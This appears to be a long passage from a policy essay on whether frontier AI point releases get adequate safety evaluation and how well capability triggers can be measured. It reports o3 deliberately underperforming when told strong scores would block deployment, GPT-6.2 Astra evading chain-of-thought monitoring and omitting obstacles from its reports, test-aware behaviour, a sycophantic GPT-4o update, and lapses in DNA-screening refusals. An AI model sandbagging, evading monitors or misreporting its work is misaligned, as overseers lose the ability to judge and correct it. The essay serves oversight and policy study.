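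This is probably the best evidence that a developer needs assessing as a whole. The result for Anthropic's newest released model, from an evaluation completed on time and published in full, was "no" in the same week that the company as a whole arrived at "yes". But the company-wide finding first came out because investors needed up-to-date information, not through the regular report. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The off-cycle rules did not clearly require one, since they cover individual models that Anthropic has released or is already using internally, and this finding rested partly on future models. A better rule would require a prompt update whenever a developer changes its mind about a major threshold, even if it cannot attribute the change to a particular model.

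### Regulating the developer

Anthropic's reports are voluntary. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulation focus mainly on the developer. They argued that compute thresholds for individual models go out of date, and that rules on particular uses of AI burden the many businesses that only apply it. In their view, the most serious risks depend on how a few large companies behave, including how they protect their secrets and what they do with models before release. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as whole organizations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested choosing which companies to cover by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, which would exempt start-ups.

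One reply is that a well-run company can still release a dangerous model. A regulator that checked only a developer's security, staffing and procedures could miss a sudden gain in the model's ability to design a virus, so rules on organizations would have to include some tests of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan could accept this without giving up much, because their proposal mainly changes who has duties, and those duties could include testing.

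The harder problem is deciding which companies to cover. Suppose the law applied to any company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A retailer that spent $1.2 billion on software for recommending products would have to report on catastrophic risks that its software could not pose. A laboratory that spent $300 million, much of it on distilling a leading competitor's model, would be exempt even if its model was nearly as capable. A revenue test would exempt a well-funded laboratory that had nothing to sell.

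Lawmakers could exempt the retailer by covering only companies that spend a lot and have also trained a frontier model. But they would then have to define a frontier model, which again means counting compute or measuring capability. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 already depend on both training compute and revenue.

These errors are easier to tolerate than errors about updates. There are far fewer developers than updates, and a developer's size usually changes slowly, so a regulator could review and correct the list once a year. The main worry would be the laboratory spending $300 million, but the regulator could deal with that case if it had the power to add companies by name, much as the European Commission can designate models.

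Once a regulator has chosen the right companies, someone must still decide which of their models the reports should cover. Developers train many exploratory versions at once, so a duty to report on every one would make the important ones hard to find. Anthropic includes an internal model when it judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, but it can only know this by testing the model first.

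## Whether point releases have escaped evaluation

A developer could try to avoid an evaluation by giving a much better model a small version number. However, most of the prominent point releases between March 2025 and November 2026 came with some kind of safety report, and the most capable came with long ones. The clearest failures were in spring 2025, and the developers did not cite a version number to justify them. Google called a model "experimental" and published its report late, while OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and gave it no system card.

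The releases in the table are well known, so they may not represent the rest. An unannounced update that nobody tested would not appear there. A missing report does not prove that a model went untested, since a company can test a model and publish nothing. The last column gives the developer's reason, if it offered one, for testing or publishing less than it might have.

| Release | Change from earlier models | What the developer tested | What it published, and when | Reason for doing less |
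|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, March 25, 2025 | Google's most capable yet, by its own account | Unclear at launch | A six-page model card, about three weeks later | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | Better than some existing OpenAI models, mainly at programming | Unclear at launch | No system card | "Not a frontier model" |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Much more flattering | The usual launch checks, with none for flattery | An explanation, after withdrawing the update | – |
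| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Less than 4x in effective compute over Opus 4 | Automated tests, voluntarily | A system card | Its policy required no new tests |
| GPT-5.1, November 12, 2025 | Roughly level with GPT-5 on safety tests | Harmful content, jailbreaks, images, hacking, self-improvement | An addendum, the same day | Safeguards largely unchanged |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | A "striking leap" on many benchmarks | A broad set of evaluations | A system card, the same day | – |
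| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Somewhat better on most hacking tests | Weapons, AI research, misalignment, hacking | A system card, but no new Risk Report | No advance beyond Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5, July 24, 2026 | Better at coding and mathematics, but not above Fable 5 overall | Evaluations under Anthropic's policy | A system card, the same day | Less need, given Fable 5's assessment |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna update, October 7, 2026 | Same names | Jailbreaks, health advice, honesty and more | A separate card, the same day | – |
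| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 23, 2026 | From 33% to 81% on a hacking test | Hacking, at least | Hacking scores, in October | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 26, 2026 | Apparently no GPT-6 Terra to compare it with | Much the same list as for Sol and Luna | An addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9, 2026 | Large gains on some benchmarks, small on others | Biology, AI research, hacking, alignment | A system card, the same day | – |
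| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement | All of OpenAI's main risk areas | A system card, the same day | – |

### GPT-4.1 and the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a company spokesperson says the model would not get a separate system card because it "is not a frontier model".

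OpenAI's reason concerned the model's capability, and on that point it may have been right. If a stronger model is already on sale, a weaker one gives a would-be attacker little that is new. But this holds only if the weaker model's safeguards are at least as strong, because someone looking for help with a weapon would choose the model that refuses less, provided it was capable enough to help. A few pages of test results would have let outsiders judge both the model's capability and its safeguards.

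OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, so outsiders could not tell at launch which dangerous-capability tests it had run, if any. The missing report does not establish that OpenAI skipped the evaluation. In California today, OpenAI would find it harder to excuse a missing report by saying that the model was not at the frontier, because SB 53's compute threshold applies regardless of how a model compares with the leaders.

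OpenAI did test the GPT-4o update released the same month. According to the company's May 2025 account, the update did well in offline tests and in trials with a small share of users, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. Those impressions were the main warning, because none of the launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

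A stricter trigger would probably not have prevented this. A full assessment would have added more tests of biology and hacking, which the update would presumably have passed. OpenAI needed a test for the fault the update had.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free on March 25, 2025. According to a timeline by PauseAI, an activist group, Google published no information about safety testing that day. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. Google later published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome".

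Google had made two relevant promises. One was a pledge at the White House in July 2023, made with other leading companies, to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google's advertising claim that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" supports that judgment. OpenAI had signed the same pledge, but it did not cover GPT-4.1 if that model was behind the frontier.

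The other promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a 2024 summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking them, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported. In their open letter, PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), the lawmakers argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not free Google from its obligations. They also complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google later confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

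A Google DeepMind spokesperson had already called any suggestion of a broken commitment "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a summary of Fortune's story. Google has a limited defense on timing, because the passages the lawmakers quote require safety tests "before deploying" a model but set no deadline for publishing the results. The lawmakers have a stronger case on outside testing, since Google had promised to disclose how governments were involved, if at all, and then would not answer when asked.

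They were also right about the label, which only describes the terms of service. Anyone could use this model and misuse it as easily as a stable one.

### Previews that came with a report

Other developers have published system cards for previews. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" in early 2025. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes extensive evaluations before deployment, which found no significant increase in risk over existing models. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model.

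At the US government's request, OpenAI first released the three GPT-5.6 models as a preview to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It published a system card at that stage and continued testing before the wider release. A staged release like this is a precaution that gives evaluators time to find faults while few people have access.

A legal exemption for previews would therefore be a mistake. It would have covered Mythos Preview, one of the largest jumps in capability of 2026, and would encourage companies to keep their best models in preview for longer. A rule could reasonably treat releases differently depending on how many people get access and what they can do with the model.

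### When a shorter evaluation made sense

#### Claude Opus 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest case of a developer following a written rule for small updates. Anthropic's policy calls for a new comprehensive assessment after a 4x gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and the *Claude 4.1 System Card* confirms that the model met neither condition.

Anthropic still ran automated tests voluntarily, to track the model's progress and check its assumptions about safety. These tests were useful because the 4x condition itself depended on automated tests in risky areas. A company that ran none would have had little basis for claiming the exemption.

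In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Mowshowitz defended the rule by arguing that nobody would want a hypothetical version 4.0.1 to need a full round of testing. That seems right, especially when the developer publishes enough to show that the update was small.

#### GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in two main versions, a conversational one called Instant and a slower one called Thinking. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that OpenAI reran its tests of disallowed content, image inputs and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI also ran two kinds of test that it had recently added to its launch checks, one covering users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covering unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

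OpenAI handled the most dangerous abilities more briefly. It carried over GPT-5's High rating and safeguards for biology and chemistry and reported no new tests in that area. For hacking and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research), it tested near-final versions and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High.

Carrying over the biology rating kept the stronger safeguards on, but it did not show how much more dangerous the models had become within the High category. The jailbreak tests partly made up for this, because they gave no sign that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Instant resisted known jailbreaks better than its predecessor, and Thinking resisted them about as well as its own predecessor.

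In the same tests, Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5's reasoning model on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI also saw a regression on requests about self-harm that included images.

Instant beat the August 15 version of GPT-5's conversational model on every content test, but it did slightly worse than the October 3 version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. Both earlier versions were called GPT-5. If OpenAI had compared Instant only with the August version, readers would not have seen the declines since October.

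OpenAI also tried the new models on some ordinary users before launch and compared their conversations with those of users on the older models. Most of the differences were uncertain because serious cases were very rare and the trials were small, but the reasoning model's improvement on emotional reliance was an exception. The same model did slightly worse than the older one in OpenAI's offline test of this problem, which uses long and deliberately difficult conversations. Both results can be right, since a model may do better in typical conversations and worse in the hardest ones.

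#### Updates to the GPT-6 family

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publishing reports on changes that it might once have made with much less explanation. It updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7 without renaming them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for the update, covers tests on jailbreaks, health advice, mental health, hallucinations, and whether the models obey restrictions and deal honestly with users. This is real progress since 2025, when OpenAI made the same general kind of change to GPT-4o, also without renaming it.

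OpenAI uses a single system card for closely related products. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a point release that seems to have had no whole-number version before it. The main *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from September 3. OpenAI added an appendix on Sol and Luna on September 22 and another a week later on "dots", which are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Neither a compute threshold nor a new model number would have prompted the second appendix, because dots use an existing model.

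Keeping one card up to date saves work but makes changes harder to trace. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The GPT-5.6 Sol that GPT-6 Astra outscores may therefore be a different version from the one in the original report. The comparison is fair to customers choosing between today's models, but it can hide how much a model has changed since its last full assessment.

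#### Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic has sometimes justified a lighter process by comparing a new model with its most capable one. For Claude Opus 4.8, it tested abilities related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. It concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and it did not publish a new Risk Report.

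*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning works only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in every relevant respect. Yet Opus 4.8 did better on two tests related to chemical and biological risk, though Anthropic discounted both results. One test measured skill at evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and the other involved predictions about RNA.

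The objection is sound in principle, and the EU Code rules out averaging scores for the same reason. But Anthropic had run and published the tests that the essay cites against the company. It had not written a new analysis of what the results meant for its overall risk, which is a less serious omission than skipping an evaluation.

Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Opus 5, even though the release had a new whole version number. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 with gains in coding, computer use and mathematics. Anthropic also noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). It relied partly on that earlier assessment and checked that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies.

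### Long reports for small numbers

The two leading point releases of November 2026 received much more testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after version 5.1, which had its own card. Both names refer to the same model, but approved Mythos users have looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a new biology exercise in which teams worked with the model on scenarios including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and one about rare earths. In each scenario, 13 or 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated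 how novel its ideas were.

Anthropic decided that these results did not reach its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not explained what higher score would have reached it. METR and the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. Anthropic carried over part of its alignment argument, presenting the risk as a change from its previous assessment. This seems a sensible way to reuse old work, because the new tests could still overturn the old conclusion.

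OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers its November release and separately assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching the High threshold for self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for admitting this openly. OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, as it had rated GPT-6 Astra in September.

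OpenAI did more than repeat its old biology tests on GPT-6.2. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several tests that were new to Turner. In one, the model had to estimate whether an experiment would support a given hypothesis. OpenAI took the answers from 21 experiments that seven academics had carried out in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly, so the model was unlikely to have seen the results in training.

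The new assessment also found weaknesses unrelated to new abilities. OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought.

SecureBio, an outside organization that tests AI models for biological risks, found another problem before release. It received access on October 26 and tested several configurations of the same underlying model, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found mixed changes in biological ability, with no clear jump. But when it switched off the separate filters that surround the model, an early configuration rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. Earlier models had refused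 more often in the same situation.

After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. All versions with the full production safeguards had refused them all along, so customers would probably have had some protection even without the fix. The fix restored a second layer of protection in case the filters failed.

A trigger based only on biological ability might have missed this problem, since SecureBio saw no distinct jump in that ability. The problem is also a reason to be careful with tests of near-final versions, like the ones OpenAI used for GPT-5.1. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It had 15 working days in all, fewer than the 20 that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI's own teams may have had longer.

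### How well version numbers track capability

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most striking example of a point release with a large gain in capability. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The predecessor was presumably Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. If so, the score rose by 48 points between versions 3 and 3.1, even with that material removed.

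Some of that gain may come from a change of product, since "Pro" could mean that K3.1 Pro is a larger or more expensive model and not just an update to K3. Even then, customers could not have learned of the change from the ".1".

Governments had paid close attention to the whole-number release. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, jointly examined K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and planned to release it as open weights by July 27. Those 11 days were valuable because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. A testing body that did such work only for whole-number releases would have missed the later and apparently much larger jump.

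Other point releases also brought substantial gains. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models a "meaningful step up" in cybersecurity. In the benchmark comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the new model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance projects, and no other listed model scored above 21.3%. It led the next-best model by only 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so a single version number could hardly describe both results.

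Claude Opus 5 had a new whole number and was a real improvement over Opus 4.8, but it was less capable overall than a model Anthropic already sold. A rule that required full assessments only for whole-number releases would have covered Opus 5 and exempted Fable 5.2, the much stronger model.

A new whole version number sometimes marks an important change. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, so an evaluator who watched for whole numbers would have been right to examine it. But the same evaluator would not have been prepared for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI released publicly with a High rating for self-improvement.

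### Avoidance or opportunity

No public evidence shows a developer choosing a smaller version number to escape an evaluation. Proving it would probably take internal messages, or a late name change that coincided with a testing deadline. Complaints about individual releases have mostly concerned missing or late reports. One exception is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of not following its own framework.

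Google came closest to using a label to escape evaluation, because it cited the word "experimental" when explaining why it had published no model card. But it also used that word for other trial models, and it did publish a card within weeks. The simplest explanation is that Google wanted to launch quickly and the label gave it a convenient reason to delay the card. The delay still left anyone who wanted to check the model's safety without a card for the first three weeks.

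The November launches show how strongly companies' desire for credit discourages them from disguising an upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) called the point release "our new frontier model", and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 credited the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics.

California's reporting rules may partly explain the improvement since spring 2025. But Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 before the state passed SB 53, and OpenAI published its GPT-5.1 addendum before the law took effect. Both companies were already reporting on some point releases, though nobody can know whether they would have continued without the law when releases became much more frequent in 2026.

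Developers can still avoid evaluation, most easily when they update a model without a public launch. OpenAI could decide without an outsider's agreement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and that GPT-6.2 Astra was. Anyone can match the October 7 change to chat-latest with a card of the same date, because OpenAI logged the change and published the card. If a developer did neither, outsiders would have no easy way to learn whether anyone had tested the new weights.

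## Whether a capability jump can be measured well enough

A trigger based on capability seems circular, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs a new safety evaluation. Quick screening tests avoid this problem only if they cover the right skills and are precise enough to distinguish a real gain from chance.

### Putting capability on one scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which leading models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. This is possible because many models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If models that score 90% on an old test score only 40% on a new one, the new one is harder, and the difference in their scores shows roughly by how much.

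The index rests on one equation:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

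Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. A single scale is reasonable because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

Recent steps between leading models have been small. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Epoch's ECI scores as 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 at 166. The two reported scores for Fable 5.1 are two points apart, as are Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Lee's comparison. A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch adds results and revises its method.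 *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such revision, which gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. This is useful for a trigger, because deciding whether to re-evaluate requires an estimate of how likely it is that the new model is better than the old one.

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time. METR paid professionals to complete about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. It runs a model on every task several times and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

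tdko recorded that the 50% horizon rose in 2025 from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 to 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase the next year was much larger. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

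*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer that released a model every month would add about 21% to the horizon with each release.

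Developers also keep their own indices. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on that index between what looked like different versions of the same underlying model, equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent trend.

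| Measure | Models compared | Step | Known uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 162 to 166 | Two published scores for Fable 5.1 differ by 2 points |
| METR's 50% time horizon | o3 and GPT-5 | Up 49% | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | About 5 hours to about 12 | 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 |
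| Anthropic's internal index | Apparent versions of one model | 1.6 to 1.7 points | Not public |

### How luck can set off a trigger or hide a gain

Suppose a developer screens every update with 200 questions about hacking, and its policy requires a full assessment after a gain of 5 percentage points. The current model answers 60% correctly. If each answer is like an independent toss of a coin that comes up "correct" 60% of the time, the standard error of one run (roughly, how far luck typically moves the score) is

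√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 points

The difference between two independent runs includes random error from both. Its standard error is √2 times that of a single run, or 4.9 points, and the 95% range is 1.96 times that, or about ±10 points.

With that much noise, a 5-point trigger is often wrong. An update that changed nothing would appear to gain 5 points or more about one time in six. The trigger would miss a true gain of 5 points about half the time and a true gain of 10 points about one time in seven.

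Adding questions narrows the range slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. Reaching ±5 points takes 800 questions and reaching ±2 takes about 4,600, but few developers have that many good questions about hacking.

A paired comparison needs fewer questions to reach the same precision. The ±10 figure assumes that each model gets its own random set of questions. If both models answer the same 200, they tend to miss the same unusually hard ones, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Suppose the models are both right or both wrong on 170 questions. Of the other 30, the updated model alone gets 20 right and the old model alone gets 10. The gain is still 5 points, but its 95% range is about ±5 instead of ±10. If the update had changed nothing and the models still disagreed on 30 questions, the measured gain would reach the trigger only about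 one time in 20.

Giving a model several attempts at each task makes a capability measurement only somewhat more reliable. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Repeating tasks with such consistent results adds almost no information, so the choice of tasks matters more than the number of attempts.

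A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) found in March that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from five research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. In January, METR (2026) had changed its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed.

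The statistics can also be misleading. In the March analysis, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. With a trigger based on that number, an improvement could look like a decline.

Some of these errors matter less to a trigger because they affect both models being compared alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The method is much better at comparing models than at deciding whether one has passed a fixed limit, such as 40 hours. That suits a rule that compares each update with the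 last fully assessed model.

Even an accurate comparison can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a doubling of the time horizon triggered a new evaluation, a much smaller improvement would be enough in the first range than in the second.

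Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size. If hours were the right unit, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Epoch's units depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis accepts, however, that the order of the scores is roughly right, so a model that scores higher is probably better. Order is enough for a trigger tied to something concrete, such as completing a particular kind of cyberattack without help, but it can't justify a general rule that a gain of 10 points is material and a gain of 9 is not.

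### Tests that models have outgrown

Chance distorts measurements of capability most when a model scores near the top of a test. On 200 questions, two runs of a model that scores 95% may differ by about 4 points through chance alone. The range from 91% to 99% covers 2.3 units on the logistic scale. The corresponding range for a model that scores 50% is wider in points, from 40% to 60%, but covers only 0.8 units. A test that measured last year's models well may therefore measure this year's very poorly if they score near the top.

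This happened to METR's tasks in 2026. None of them took a person more than 30 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Beyond that point, a large gain in ability could look much like no gain.

METR's November update includes far longer tasks, but paying several experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive, so evaluators more often have to guess how long a person would need. In METR's March analysis, 20% of such guesses were off by more than a factor of four.

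Specialists also still have to write new tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The decision also required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like".

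The same kind of doubt was behind November's disagreement over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well to either side of a threshold of 2.

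### Models that can do more than they show

A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators try. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). The company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. But a developer that tested one version without these techniques and the next version with them could see a jump that came mostly from the change in testing. Using them only on the earlier version could hide a real jump.

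Good elicitation is slow, and METR's process takes at least one to two weeks. METR first experiments on a small set of tasks to find the software that suits a model best. It then makes about 1,000 runs, repairs broken tasks, checks that the model had enough computing power, and reviews suspicious successes by hand. In May 2026 it still listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. This process is too slow to screen weekly updates, so most screening has to rely on cruder tests.

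Safeguards can also distort the measurement. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request, some users received an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, so its score for Fable 5 was partly a score for Opus 4.8. The distortion is probably worse in hacking and biology, because those are the requests the filters are meant to stop.

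Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the actual test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only during tests, although recognizing a test does not make it do so.

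A capability trigger could even give a model a reason to hide what it can do. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, put OpenAI's o3 in a situation where documents suggested that a model that did too well in chemistry would not be deployed. In some runs, o3 deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers built the situation to provoke this, so the result is a poor guide to how often models underperform in ordinary tests. But it does show that a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, since a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks.

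Evaluators have some defenses against misleading results. For METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. But reviewing written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is sometimes better at evading this kind of monitoring.

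### A jump in one dangerous skill

A general index can stay on trend while one part of it moves sharply. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. On this index, it found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

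The overall ranking can also hide fields in which the higher-ranked model is behind. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 in Lee's overall comparison and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer that screened only with the overall score would not know which kind of specialist to consult.

Training methods make uneven progress likely. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Hacking is similar, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. A developer that trains a model heavily on programming may therefore unintentionally make the model better at hacking, while its scores in other areas barely change.

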